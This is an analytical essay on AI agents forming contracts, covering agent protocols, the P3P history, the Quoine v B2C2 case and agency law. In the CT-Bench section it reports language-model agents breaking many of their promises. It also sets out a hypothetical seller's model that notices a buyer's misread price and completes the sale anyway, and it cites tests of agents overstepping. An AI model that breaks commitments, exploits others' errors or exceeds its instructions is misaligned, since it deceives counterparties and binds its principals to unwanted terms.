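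JADE, a Java toolkit for building agents, includes a ready-made class called *ContractNetInitiator* for the buyer's side of a contract net. The programmer fills in what the agent should do with each kind of reply, so the sequence of messages was not the hard part to build. In *Beyond Message Passing*, Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) point to the older standards' complexity and their poor fit with the programming interfaces that web services came to use. Those are plausible reasons for a web company to avoid the standards, but the paper gives no figures for the effort involved.

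Petrova and colleagues cite publication counts as evidence of weak demand. Work on FIPA's language and on agent communication languages peaked in 2003, at 43.6 per 100,000 computer science publications. The phrase "agentic AI" reached 806.6 per 100,000 in the first five months of 2026. These counts measure researchers' attention, which is a poor substitute for commercial demand. The timing is better evidence, since large companies began to issue new agent protocols soon after language models made agents useful. But language models also removed much of the need for hand-written vocabularies, so the timing fits both weak demand and costly vocabularies as explanations. The two probably reinforced each other, because few firms would pay for a vocabulary that few agents could use.

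### What A2A and MCP specify

The AI company Anthropic launched the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024, and Google followed with the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025. MCP lets an agent discover and call outside tools and data sources. A2A lets agents send messages to each other, and gives each task an identifier and a set of states.

Yuan and colleagues compared 18 such protocols. They found strong support for transporting messages and specifying their format, but much less for establishing that both sides mean the same thing. They looked for ways to ask for clarification, to keep a shared context, and to verify that an action is permitted and correct. By their assessment, MCP has none of these, while A2A has the first two and partial support for verification. Elsewhere in the survey, though, they group A2A with MCP as protocols that guarantee well-formed messages without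 settling how agents interpret them.

Fleming and colleagues at the networking company Cisco likewise find that both protocols standardise the format of messages but not the meaning of their contents. They propose an added layer with message types for proposing, accepting, rejecting and counter-proposing, most of which FIPA had more than 20 years earlier.

Neither comparison describes a field in A2A or MCP for who owes what to whom, on what condition, or how the obligation ends. By their account, an agent can report through A2A that a task has reached a certain state, but whether its reply also bound a customer for 12 months depends on the text of the reply and the applicable law. Language models can read such text without FIPA's vocabularies, but they may guess at what it leaves out.

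In one test by Fleming and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had to interpret 57 flight requests that left the choice of airline unresolved. It got none of them fully right when it had to guess, 67% when it could decide whether to ask, and 72% when the protocol made it check every required field and ask about any that were missing or unclear. Removing the list of possible airlines did not change the last figure, so the gain came from checking the fields and not from a shared vocabulary. The researchers ran the test only once, with a simulated customer who always answered correctly. Still, the result suggests a simple safeguard for access terms. An agent required to fill in "minimum period" before accepting an offer would at least notice when the offer did not mention one.

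### Contracts that language models write for themselves

In July 2026, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues tested whether language-model agents gain from being able to bind themselves (*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*). Their benchmark, CT-Bench, is a two-player game on a board of 16 squares. To enter a square, a player gives up a chip of the square's colour. Red starts with 14 red chips, Blue with 14 blue ones, and each also has two green chips for neutral squares. A player who reaches the far corner scores 20 points plus 5 for each leftover chip, and one who never gets there scores nothing.

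In the main version, players can promise to pay for some of each other's moves and can later break those promises. Six models (GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, two Llama models and two Qwen models) each played against a copy of themselves on 80 boards. On average they broke 32% of these promises, but the rate ranged from 1% for Haiku to 94% for the smaller Qwen model.

Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate a contract before the first move. In the structured version, a separate judge model turns the agreement into a list of squares, each with a giver, a receiver and a colour. Every entry is in effect a commitment C(giver, receiver, receiver moves to the square, giver pays the chip). The game carries out each commitment automatically, and a giver who has run out of chips scores zero. In the prose version, the judge rereads the whole negotiation at each move to decide whether the agreement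 covers that move. In a third version, the contract doesn't cover squares, and players can instead promise each other up to 20 of their points for finishing.

The structured contracts raised the players' combined score from 77% to 89% of the maximum. The form of the contract mattered most on the 20 boards where neither player could finish without the other.

| Arrangement | Games in which both players finished |
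|---|---|
| No contract | 61% |
| Structured contract | 79% |
| Prose contract | 46% |

Prose contracts thus did worse than none. Prose and structured agreements both covered roughly 2.6 squares a game, but the two players together needed four, so they had to trade further for the rest. Players with prose contracts proposed about half as many extra trades, and they cited the existing contract in 94% of their refusals, against 74% with structured contracts. They seem to have relied on an agreement without checking that it covered everything they needed. Most access terms are written in prose, and an agent could make the same mistake with them.

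On 40 boards, Red could finish alone and Blue could not, but both could still gain from a deal. For example, if Red reaches the corner in six moves with its own chips, it keeps ten chips and scores 70, while Blue scores nothing. If Red also uses one of its chips for one of Blue's six moves, Red drops to 65 and Blue rises to 75. Blue can then hand over 10 points, which leaves Red with 75 and Blue with 65, both more than they would score without a deal.

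The models rarely found such deals. Without contracts, no model left both players better off on any of these boards than they would have been alone. Structured contracts raised Blue's average score by 68% but made no significant difference to Red's. In 49% of cases the two sides promised to cover equal numbers of squares, so Red's agent got little for its stronger position. The points contracts were often one-sided, and on 39% of these boards only one player was to receive anything from the other. Across all versions the agents accepted 86% of contracts, which suggests that they were more willing to agree than to work out what an agreement was worth.

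Wyse and colleagues played most boards only once per model, and all six models date from 2025, so newer ones may bargain better. The game also enforces structured contracts perfectly, which no court does. A customer who needs a particular service is in Blue's position, and on these boards Blue gained most from contracts. But in the points version, when Red's agent made take-it-or-leave-it demands, it secured on average 7.4 points more than it promised in return, and most online services present their terms that way.

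## P3P: browsers that were meant to negotiate privacy terms

In the late 1990s, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, tried to make browsers negotiate one kind of access term, the use of personal data. Under its Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), people would enter their preferences once, and the browser would reach an agreement with each website for them. The alternative was to read every site's privacy policy. *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Cranor, 2012) cites an estimate that reading the policy of each site a person visits once a year would take 244 hours a year. Some supporters also hoped for a market in which people could shop around for privacy or accept a discount in exchange for their data.

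Lorrie Cranor, a computer scientist, worked on P3P while at the telecoms company AT&T and wrote much of its recorded history. She defended the standard in 2002, shortly before its release, but by 2012 she called it "useless". Her later verdict is more persuasive because she was criticising her own work.

### The plan to haggle

The idea for P3P grew out of a system for labelling web pages by their suitability for children. *The Role of Privacy Advocates and Data Protection Authorities* (Cranor, 2002) reports that Paul Resnick, who co-chaired that project, proposed in June 1996 to extend it so that people could negotiate with websites over personal data. He was speaking at a workshop of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, where some privacy advocates warned that the scheme would need laws and enforcement behind it. The W3C launched P3P as an official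 project in May 1997.

The March 1998 draft *P3P Protocol and Data Transport Working Group Draft White Paper* (DesAutels, Lucas and Reagle, 1998) defines 13 types of message, including ones to make a proposal, accept it, refuse it and stop negotiating. A proposal lists the data the site wants, the purpose and the conditions. It can also describe a benefit, such as a discount, that might persuade the user to make an exception.

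In one of their examples, a browser requests a page and the site replies that it needs an agreement first. The site asks to assign an identifier that would let it recognise the visitor, though not by name, on this and later visits. The browser refuses and proposes one for the current visit only. The site accepts, the browser sends the data, and the page appears, possibly without the user noticing any of this.

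Accepting a proposal under this draft created an agreement that both sides could identify later, whereas an agent that accepts a proposal in FIPA only states an intention. The agreement contained a "fingerprint" of the proposal, a short code computed from its text that changes if anyone alters a word. But the first version had no digital signatures, so users could not prove that a site had agreed to anything. A browser that had not kept the proposal's text could request it from the site, but the site could reply that it no longer had a copy.

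The draft let browser makers decide whether the browser should consult its user before accepting a site's proposal. A site could also accept a browser's counter-proposal without further confirmation. A P3P browser could therefore have committed its user to terms the user had never seen, as an AI agent can today.

Another drawback of counter-proposals, DesAutels and colleagues warn, is that they reveal what a user will accept, and a site could use this information to shape its later proposals. A browser could limit the damage by breaking off and reconnecting under a new identifier. A plain refusal revealed less, but it gave the site little help in finding a better offer, because the draft had no working way for the browser to indicate which practice was unacceptable. Jennings and colleagues criticised simple accept-or-reject bargaining for the same reason.

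Even P3P's designers did not expect much negotiation. They assumed most sites would have one or a few policies and make "take it or leave it" offers.

### From haggling to notice

The W3C dropped negotiation in stages. It first replaced repeated offers with a single round, in which the site had to make all its offers at once and the browser could choose one. It then removed offers and agreements altogether. Under P3P 1.0, released in 2002, sites published their privacy practices in a format that software could read.

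Cranor explained in 2002 that the change made P3P simpler and let sites adopt it without adding special software to their servers. Browsers could also show people a site's practices without having to judge them. Ten years later she gave two more reasons: companies had shown little interest in negotiation, and some people doubted that it would benefit consumers. She considered complexity and the lack of interest the main causes.

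She supports the doubt about consumers by citing *Protocols for automated negotiations with buyer anonymity and seller reputations* (Cranor and Resnick, 2000), a theoretical analysis. By her summary, it showed that negotiation under P3P would probably encourage websites to adopt strategies that do not benefit consumers' privacy. Preibusch was more optimistic in *Implementing Privacy Negotiations in E-Commerce* (2005). Preibusch modelled a service that faces several types of user and argued that negotiation could produce efficient contracts where a single policy for everyone could not. Preibusch also proposed an extension to restore negotiation to P3P, with support in the Mozilla browser.

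An invented example shows how negotiation could harm or help. Suppose 100 people visit a site. Forty would prefer a temporary identifier but would accept a permanent one. Another 55 would accept only a temporary one, and five would accept neither. A temporary identifier earns the site 1 cent per visitor. The table shows the site's total earnings if a permanent identifier earns 2 cents or 3 cents per visitor.

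| What the site asks for | Permanent identifier earns 2 cents | Permanent identifier earns 3 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent only | 80 cents | 120 cents |
| Temporary only | 95 cents | 95 cents |
| Permanent first, then temporary for those who refuse | 135 cents | 175 cents |

At 2 cents, a site that can make only one offer asks for the temporary identifier. If it can bargain, it asks for the permanent one first, so 40 people give up more data and no visitor gains. At 3 cents, a site with one offer asks for the permanent identifier and loses 60 visitors. If it can bargain, 55 of them return on terms they accept. Whether consumers gain from bargaining therefore depends on what the site would have offered without it.

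The 40 people could protect themselves with browsers that always refuse the first request. But if every browser did this, the site would earn only 95 cents by opening with the permanent identifier. It could earn 120 cents, at 3 cents per identifier, by making a final demand for it instead. A single round of offers has the same problem. Every browser would pick the mildest offer, so the site would have little reason to include it unless it could attach a discount to the more intrusive one.

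### How Internet Explorer filtered cookies

A full P3P policy resembled a multiple-choice form. For each group of data, the site chose from 17 categories, 12 purposes, six types of recipient and five rules on how long it would keep the data. Sites could also send a compact policy, which used short codes called tokens to summarise their use of cookies, the small files that let a site recognise a browser. For example, "FIN" meant financial information and "TEL" meant telemarketing.

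Microsoft's Internet Explorer 6, released in 2001, was the first major browser to use P3P. Its default setting focused on third-party cookies, which come from companies such as advertising networks whose content appears on other sites' pages. The browser blocked a third-party cookie if it came without a compact policy, or if the policy described collecting personally identifiable data without letting the user opt in or out.

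This was much less than the W3C had planned, but the browser still accepted or refused on its user's behalf after reading a statement of terms. It also gave companies a reason to adopt P3P, and advertising networks widely did, as did about a third of the most popular websites. Few users knew about P3P. Cranor asked hundreds of people at her talks, and almost nobody outside groups of privacy experts had heard of it.

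### The 2010 study of compact policies

In *Token Attempt* (2010), Leon, Cranor and colleagues used a program to check compact policies collected from 33,139 websites and found errors in 11,176, or 34%. Of the 100 most visited sites, 48 had a compact policy, and 21 of those policies contained errors. The most common error was a missing token, found in 19% of all policies. Another 12% contained tokens that P3P did not define. Some policies contradicted themselves, for example by stating that the site contacted people but collected no contact details.

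The 34% is a rough guide to how many policies were wrong. The program could not compare a policy with what the site did, so it missed any false statement in the correct format. But six domains that hosted many sites produced nearly 40% of the faulty policies, and counting each distinct policy once per domain lowers the share to 24%. Most of the sites came from the records of a search engine built around P3P, so they were not a random sample of the web.

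Faulty policies got past the filter because Internet Explorer looked only for combinations of tokens that described unacceptable practices. It ignored tokens it did not recognise and did not check whether required ones were missing.

| What a third-party site sends | What it tells the browser about data use | Default result |
|---|---|---|
| No compact policy | Nothing | Blocked |
| An accurate policy admitting to the use of identifiable data with no opt-out | What the site does | Blocked |
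| "AMZN", used by Amazon | Nothing | Accepted |
| "DSP LAW", used by Facebook | Nothing, only how it resolves disputes | Accepted |
| "CAO PSA OUR", used by thousands of sites | Neither what data the site collects nor how long it keeps them | Accepted |

Microsoft's support website had recommended the last of these for sites whose own content Internet Explorer wrongly treated as third-party. Leon and colleagues found it 2,756 times, and only 31 of those sites had the full policy that the standard required. A blog run by the technology publisher O'Reilly offered another ready-made policy as a trick for getting cookies past any privacy setting, and the researchers found that one 4,360 times. Their program could detect no error in it, so it is not among the 11,176. They checked 30 of the sites that used it. They could find no ordinary privacy policy at 15, and none of the policies at the other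 15 properly matched the compact one.

Internet Explorer's default setting let through about 98% of the faulty policies and more than 99% of those without detectable errors, so an invalid policy gave a site no special advantage. To avoid being blocked, a site mainly needed to send some policy, valid or not. These rates do not show that most sites behaved well, because a site whose honest policy led to blocking had a strong reason to replace it with one that would be let through.

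Leon and colleagues conclude that most errors came from web administrators who wanted to avoid the filter and did not consider whether their policies were accurate. The evidence is indirect but fairly strong. Thousands of sites had copied identical policies, and only 10% of sites with faulty compact policies had a full policy, compared with 27% of the others. Some errors look like honest mistakes, such as "OPT" for "OTP".

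An AI agent that only searches access terms for bad clauses would have the same weakness as Internet Explorer. It would accept an offer that left out the minimum period and refuse one that stated it. The agent could avoid this by asking for the missing information or refusing the offer, but this would not protect it against false information.

### Why P3P failed

Limited browser support is one explanation for P3P's low adoption. Netscape 7 supported P3P, but Firefox, Safari and Chrome never did, and Facebook gave the lack of browser support as a reason for not having a P3P policy. The W3C closed the working group in 2006 because too few companies were taking part. Support from more browsers might have increased adoption, but what happened with Internet Explorer suggests that it would also have led to more empty policies unless those browsers checked policies better than Internet Explorer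 did.

Critics also called the vocabulary both too complicated and not expressive enough. The designers cut about three dozen proposed types of data recipient to six. Some commercial sites chose the purpose "historical", which the designers intended for government agencies that had to preserve records by law.

Compact policies had a more serious defect because they could not show which data was used in which way. If a site shared anonymous preferences with other companies but kept contact details to itself, its compact policy would list both kinds of data together with the sharing, and the site would appear to share everything. Cranor thinks Internet Explorer would probably have blocked Facebook's cookies if Facebook had described its practices accurately, partly because of this defect and partly because Facebook offered no way to opt out of tracking. Honest companies could therefore lose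 by using P3P as intended. Still, a poor vocabulary does not explain why Facebook's entire policy in 2009 was the invented token "HONK". Cranor notes that few critics gave concrete examples of practices that the full vocabulary could not express.

A lack of enforcement better explains the empty policies. Regulators from several countries agreed in 2002 that consumers should be able to rely on a site's P3P policy, and the FTC already took action against companies with deceptive privacy policies. Yet by June 2012 no regulator had publicly taken action over a P3P policy. TRUSTe, which certifies websites' privacy practices, did not routinely check P3P policies either. Of the 391 certified sites with a compact policy, 134 had errors in that policy, about the same share as in the whole sample.

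Users who went to court had to show that a false policy had harmed them. In December 2011, a judge dismissed a class action over Amazon's compact policy, largely because the plaintiffs had not alleged harm. They revised their complaint, and the judge let one claim proceed in June 2012.

Cranor considers the lack of incentives the largest barrier to P3P's adoption. By the time P3P came out, pressure from the American government had faded and companies had lost interest. Internet Explorer did create an incentive, because it could block third-party cookies from companies without a compact policy. Companies responded by writing a large number of policies to get past this filter. An incentive to publish terms therefore has to come with a penalty for publishing false ones.

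Some privacy advocates did not believe that making policies easier to understand would improve privacy, and they feared that P3P would give companies an excuse to delay privacy laws. A laboratory study by Cranor and others gives some evidence against the first objection. In the study, 89 people used a shopping search engine to buy two products with their own credit cards. The shops with the best privacy policies charged the most. Without privacy ratings, most people bought from the cheapest shops, but when the search results included ratings, a significant number paid extra for better privacy. This shows that people can use such information when they see it at the right moment, but Internet Explorer never showed it to them then.

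The claim about delay is harder to test. The United States still had no comprehensive privacy law in 2012, as the critics would have predicted. But companies had largely lost interest in P3P ten years earlier, so P3P is unlikely to have been the main obstacle throughout.

### Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control

Later privacy signals help to separate these explanations because they do not need a complicated vocabulary. Do Not Track adds one line to each browser request, telling the site that the user does not want to be tracked. Firefox and Internet Explorer introduced it in 2011. Cranor found that by 2012 few websites acted on it, and a W3C working group was struggling to agree on what "tracking" meant. A 2013 California law required websites to disclose how they responded to the signal but did not require them to obey it. The W3C closed the group in January 2019 without an agreed standard,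 and Mozilla removed the setting from Firefox in early 2025.

Global Privacy Control, which privacy organisations, publishers and browser makers introduced in 2020, is also a one-line signal. It asks a site not to sell the user's personal data or share it for certain kinds of advertising. Californians have a legal right to refuse this, and state rules require covered businesses to treat the signal as a valid refusal. In August 2022, California's attorney general announced a $1.2 million settlement with the cosmetics retailer Sephora, which the state had accused of ignoring the signal, among other violations. Colorado, Connecticut and several other states have similar requirements. The signal remains in use, and a California law signed in October 2025 requires browser makers to offer a setting for such signals from 1 January 2027.

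The two signals are technically almost the same, so the comparison suggests that legal backing matters a great deal. But penalties may not explain the whole difference, because California law also defined what a site has to do when it receives Global Privacy Control, while supporters of Do Not Track never settled that question. The Sephora case also shows that companies don't always comply with a legal duty.

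Global Privacy Control also carries little risk of binding users unwisely, because the browser accepts no terms and only exercises a right the user already has. MyTerms, a later standard, again involves an agreement, with privacy terms that the individual proposes. An agent that needs a better price or a shorter minimum period must also seek an agreement, because the law rarely entitles a customer to either.

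## Quoine v B2C2 and who is bound by a contract that software makes

A person whose software has accepted an offer may later want to get out of the deal. The Singapore Court of Appeal decided such a case in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), after trading programs exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. As far as the judges knew, nobody had previously raised the defence of mistake over contracts made by trading algorithms. They held by four to one that the trades were valid contracts.

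### The trades of April 2017

Quoine ran an exchange where users traded cryptocurrencies with one another. To keep the market active, it also placed its own standing orders to buy and sell, using a program that copied prices from other exchanges. It estimated that it did around 98% of such trading. B2C2, an English firm, traded on the exchange through software written almost entirely by its director, Maxime Boonen.

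B2C2's program based its prices on the 20 best orders on the exchange. Boonen wanted it to keep running when it found too few orders, so he gave it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per unit of the currency ether. The market price at the time of the dispute was about 0.04 bitcoin.

On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its pricing program, which then lost access to outside prices. The existing orders gradually ran out. Two customers, Pulsar Trading Capital and Yu Tomita, had borrowed ether from Quoine, whose software monitored whether they could still repay it. The table shows how the programs interacted six days later.

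| Program | Normal task | What it did on 19 April |
|---|---|---|
| Quoine's pricing program | Place orders at prices copied from other exchanges | Placed no new orders for ether against bitcoin |
| Quoine's loan monitor | Estimate what borrowers would pay to buy back the ether they owe, and force the purchase if their collateral is too small | Calculated from the few remaining orders that the collateral was too small, and bought ether at the best price on offer |
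| B2C2's trading program | Sell at prices based on the 20 best orders, or on the fallback price if there are too few | Offered ether at 9.99999 and 10 bitcoin |

B2C2 sold 309.25 ether for 3,092.52 bitcoin in 13 trades. That ether was worth about 12.4 bitcoin at the market rate. The borrowers did not have enough bitcoin to pay, so their balances fell below zero. At 6.15 the next morning, Boonen emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine reversed the trades that day, and B2C2 sued.

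Quoine's terms of use described a filled order as irreversible, but Quoine relied on a risk statement, posted on its website a month earlier, that allowed it to cancel trades made at an "aberrant value". The court held that this cancellation clause had never become part of the contract because Quoine had not given users sufficient notice of it, even though the terms reserved the right to change them at any time, with or without notice.

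### The majority's test

Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake, which Singapore law recognises in two forms. At common law, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knew this. In equity, a court can set the contract aside if the other side should have known of the mistake and acted unconscionably.

Neither form easily fits a deal between programs, because no human knew about the trades when they happened. The majority held that the programs had formed contracts anyway. Both sides had chosen to trade through software and had not kept a right to review the results. The judges refused to consider what the traders would have agreed to face to face, since they had not dealt that way.

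The judges then had to decide whose knowledge counted. B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. The majority could therefore trace its behaviour to Boonen's choices, and examined what he knew between writing the program and the trades. For the defence to succeed, he had to have known, or at least should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept his fallback price, and he had to have been trying to take advantage of such a mistake.

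The trial judge had found that Boonen chose the price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. Boonen thought trades at that price unlikely but possible, and he learned of Quoine's fault only afterwards. The majority accepted these findings and rejected the defence.

The majority also held that the borrowers had not been mistaken about a term, because the programs had set the price as designed. The borrowers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, and a mistake about circumstances does not make a contract void at common law. The majority cited an English case, *Statoil*, in which an employee settled a claim for shipping delays after getting the date of unloading wrong. The other side noticed the error and said nothing, but the settlement was still binding.

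Under this distinction, a principal can still be bound by many unwise contracts. Suppose an agent accepts the 12-month map-data offer because it wrongly believes that the firm's project will last a year. The agent's mistake is about the firm's needs, not the terms, so under the rule in *Statoil* the firm would have to pay even if the seller had spotted the error.

In the Singapore International Commercial Court's *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), the trial judge refused to order Quoine to return the bitcoin to B2C2 because its price had risen so much that returning it would have caused Quoine substantial hardship. He left the amount of damages for a later hearing.

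### Mance's dissent

Jonathan Mance, a retired British judge who sat on the court, agreed that the common-law defence failed but would have let Quoine cancel the trades in equity. His test was whether any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have seen at once that a fundamental error had occurred. Boonen's email showed that he himself had concluded the next morning that there had been such an error.

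Mance objected that the majority's test made the facts of the trades almost irrelevant. Under that test, Quoine had to show that Boonen believed, long before the trades, that nobody would ever pay 10 bitcoin except by mistake. Boonen could answer that some unfathomable market event might one day justify the price, although no such event had ever happened. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," Mance wrote. He also did not consider Quoine's carelessness decisive, since the same failure could have happened without it, for example if a mouse had chewed through a cable.

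The majority's rule gives traders more certainty, because a court will not review the price afterwards. Mance accepted somewhat less certainty to prevent a windfall. His rule was also narrower than it may appear, because he relied on Quoine being able to reverse the trades without harming anyone else. B2C2's software had already sold almost a third of the bitcoin on other exchanges, but nobody argued that this prevented a reversal.

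Mance also raised a question about authority that neither side had argued. Most of the bitcoin that Quoine's software sold for Pulsar was not in Pulsar's account. He doubted that Quoine could have had apparent authority to sell assets that its customer did not own. The same question could arise if an AI agent committed its principal to pay more than the principal had.

Even Mance's approach would rarely help someone whose agent accepts an ordinary bad deal. For example, the 12-month map-data offer costs about 2.3 times what the data are worth to the firm, but a seller who receives an order at the advertised price has no reason to suspect a mistake, because other customers may need the data all year.

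### When a language model chooses the terms

The majority's test depends on tracing a program's output to a human decision. A language model can respond differently to the same request, and usually nobody has written a rule that fixes which terms it will accept. One company trains the model, another may write its standing instructions, and the user asks it for map data. Perhaps none of them had any belief about the terms the agent later finds. The trial judge had expected the law to develop further for artificial intelligence that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

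Suppose the firm's agent misreads $40 a month for 12 months as $40 for the whole year. The seller also uses a language model, which logs that the buyer seems to have misread the price but completes the sale without correcting the error. If a human sales clerk had noticed the mistake, the firm could have escaped the contract, because the error concerned the price and the seller knew about it. But no human knew in this case, so a court that considered only the programmer's knowledge might hold the firm to the full $480.

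The majority quoted a warning from the legal scholars Low and Mik that if only human knowledge at the moment of contracting counted, anyone who traded through software would be immune from the defence of mistake. The majority avoided that outcome by looking at what the programmer had known earlier, but this works poorly when no programmer considered the relevant terms.

The judgment leaves some room to adapt. The judges were willing to consider the knowledge of someone who runs a program, learns of a mistake before the contract is made, and lets the program continue in order to profit from the mistake. This could cover a seller who learns from its logs that its agent regularly exploits misreadings but leaves the agent running. The judges also treated wilful blindness as actual knowledge, which might cover a seller who suspected the agent was doing this and avoided checking.

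Mance's test is easier to apply to language models. A judge could consider what a reasonable person would have concluded from the messages and the log, without finding a human who reached that conclusion at the time. The judge would still need evidence, and if the seller had received only a click on its standard offer, nothing would have revealed the buyer's mistake.

### The American statutes

The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws (1999), is the main source of US law on contracts made by software. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it. UETA defines an "electronic agent" as a program that independently starts an action or responds to electronic messages without a person reviewing each step. Its drafters explained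 that such a program binds the person who uses it, even if nobody reviews the transaction.

They regarded the program as a tool. If a company's computer automatically orders more stock, the order counts as the company's own act. But they foresaw that artificial intelligence might allow programs "to act autonomously, and not just automatically". They expected courts to interpret the definition to take account of such programs if they appeared.

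UETA leaves ordinary contract law in place. It prevents a court from rejecting a contract merely because it is electronic, and mostly leaves the effect of mistakes to other rules. It also provides that a sender who prevents the recipient from saving or printing an electronic record cannot enforce that record against the recipient.

The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also applies in New York. It prevents courts from rejecting a contract solely because electronic agents helped form it, as long as their actions are legally attributable to the person to be bound. That condition leaves open whether a user is bound when an AI agent disobeys them.

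UETA's special rule on errors protects fewer people than one might expect. Under the version in the Arizona Legislature's *Effect of change or error*, an individual can undo an error they made while dealing with another person's electronic agent if that agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. The rule was designed for a shopper who types 10 instead of 1 on a website with no confirmation page.

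If the shopper's own AI agent orders ten items instead of one, the shopper has not made the error, so the rule's wording does not seem to cover them. The rule gives more protection to a person who makes a mistake while talking to a shop's AI agent.

A separate provision, which may help firms as well as individuals, applies when the two sides have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors in their messages. If only one side follows the procedure, that side can escape the effect of an error the other would have caught by following it too. A buyer and a seller could, for example, agree that their software must compare the monthly price and minimum period before a sale. This might help with garbled or altered terms, but the seller has to agree to the check, and the check would not reveal that the buyer had no use for a 12-month plan.

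### UNCITRAL's rule on unexpected actions

UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations commission that works to harmonise trade law, published a more recent set of rules, the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which it had adopted in July 2024. That December, the UN General Assembly passed a resolution without a vote, *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), which recommends that all states consider the model law. A model law has no legal force in a country until that country enacts it.

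The Model Law covers both deterministic and non-deterministic systems. Courts may not reject a contract solely because no human reviewed the system's actions. The parties can agree on how to attribute those actions. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to perform it, even if the result was unexpected. According to the accompanying guide, relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action.

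Article 8 then softens this rule. It prevents the other side from relying on an action if two conditions are met:

- The party to whom the action belongs could not reasonably have expected it.
- The other side knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that this party did not expect it.

UNCITRAL's guide describes an action as unexpected if it leads to a contract that the party, had it known, would have refused or accepted only on fundamentally different terms. That is close to binding someone unwisely. But the conditions exclude most of the examples considered so far. For example, a seller who sees an ordinary order for a 12-month plan has no reason to know that the customer did not expect it.

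The first condition could become harder to satisfy as people learn more about how AI agents fail. A seller could cite tests such as those by Zhang and colleagues to argue that a user should have expected the agent to overstep, although those tests do not measure how often agents overstep in ordinary use.

Article 8 also does not directly address cases where the other side is represented by software. UNCITRAL considered a separate rule for determining a party's state of mind, perhaps from a system's design and the circumstances in which it was put into operation, but left the matter to judges. The phrase "could reasonably be expected to have known" at least allows a judge to look beyond what a particular programmer believed, which brings the rule closer to Mance's test than to the majority's.

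Countries that enact the Model Law can leave out Article 8, and where it applies, the parties can agree to exclude it. UNCITRAL wanted businesses to agree between themselves who bears the risk of unexpected actions, and trading partners of similar size may do so. But the service writes most access terms and could add a clause that makes every action of the customer's agent binding.

### Whether an AI agent can be a legal agent

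These statutes attribute an AI agent's actions to its user but do not make it a legal agent. Deborah DeMott, who led the drafting of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, argues in a forthcoming article, *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency*, that it cannot be one. She describes agentic AI as "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user". Mik (2026) reviews the article in *A Warning on Agentic AI* and largely agrees.

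Her argument depends on the requirements of agency, which is a relationship between two persons who both consent to it. The agent owes the principal loyalty, accepts the principal's control and must pay for losses that it wrongfully causes. Even software that can work without supervision cannot consent and has no assets to pay with.

DeMott nevertheless thinks that courts could borrow the doctrine of apparent authority. Someone who presents an AI agent to others as able to make deals could then be liable when it departs from its instructions, since outsiders cannot see those instructions. Mik considers this unnecessary because, if the software is a tool, its user is responsible without any further doctrine. Mik also doubts that customers using a company's chatbot usually perceive a principal and a separate agent.

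The Canadian case *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024) supports this last point. The airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. When the airline refused to pay, he took it to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website, as Mik notes, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It ordered the airline to pay him about C$650 in damages for negligent misrepresentation.

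The decision makes it hard for a service to deny responsibility for what its software tells customers. It does not settle whether a customer's own agent can bind the customer, because the tribunal was compensating a man for misleading information and did not have to decide whether a chatbot had accepted an offer. A company also chooses its chatbot and can test it, while an ordinary user may know very little about how a purchased AI agent works.

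If agency law applied in full, a principal would also normally be treated as knowing what the agent knows about matters relevant to the agent's duties. In the invented case of the misread price, the firm could then argue that the seller knew about the mistake because of the remark in its model's log. DeMott recognizes that such a rule might simplify lawsuits, but warns that it could treat users as knowing everything their AI systems had processed.

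Mik is cautious about this idea because the doctrine was developed for human memory, and it is hard to extract what a neural network "knows" from its internal values. That objection is weaker for a written log. But the rule would also work against customers. If an agent had processed 40 pages of access terms, the law might treat its user as having read every clause.

### Using agency law to limit AI agents

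Other scholars use agency law to identify what could go wrong when people delegate to AI agents. Kolt (2026) warns that an agent may know things its principal does not, have too much discretion, or be disloyal. The usual remedies for these familiar problems are to offer incentives, monitor the agent and enforce duties afterwards. Kolt doubts they will work well for systems that make decisions at great speed and scale, in ways people cannot interpret, and argues for new technical and legal infrastructure.

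*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) compares the legal and technical approaches to incomplete instructions. Both fields have methods for making an agent do what its principal wants and no more. In a later article, Desai and Riedl (2026) argue that ordinary software engineering can address some of agency law's concerns more effectively than the law does with human agents. Their main example is client-server architecture, in which one program sends requests and another decides whether to carry them out. A company can set a $500 spending limit for an employee and sue if the employee exceeds it, but a payment server can refuse a $501 purchase before it happens. Newer protocols for signed mandates take the same approach as the payment server.

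*Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous conference submission, agrees with Stern and Greenwood that the provider of an AI agent might be the legal agent. Its example is an invented literary agency, LitAI, which uses AI to offer authors' books to publishers. LitAI would be the author's legal agent and would take full responsibility for what its software does. Stern and Greenwood note that some providers already describe themselves as the customer's agent in their terms, while others may prefer to be independent contractors because an agent's duties are demanding.

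The LitAI proposal gives users someone to sue, but providers can limit what a customer recovers by putting liability caps and arbitration clauses in their terms. *Agents Aren't Agents* also argues that the model's loyalty is divided from the start, because trainers, hosting companies, developers and users all give it instructions. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, likewise finds that "shadow principals" undermine the goals of agency law, but wants to adapt the law rather than abandon it.

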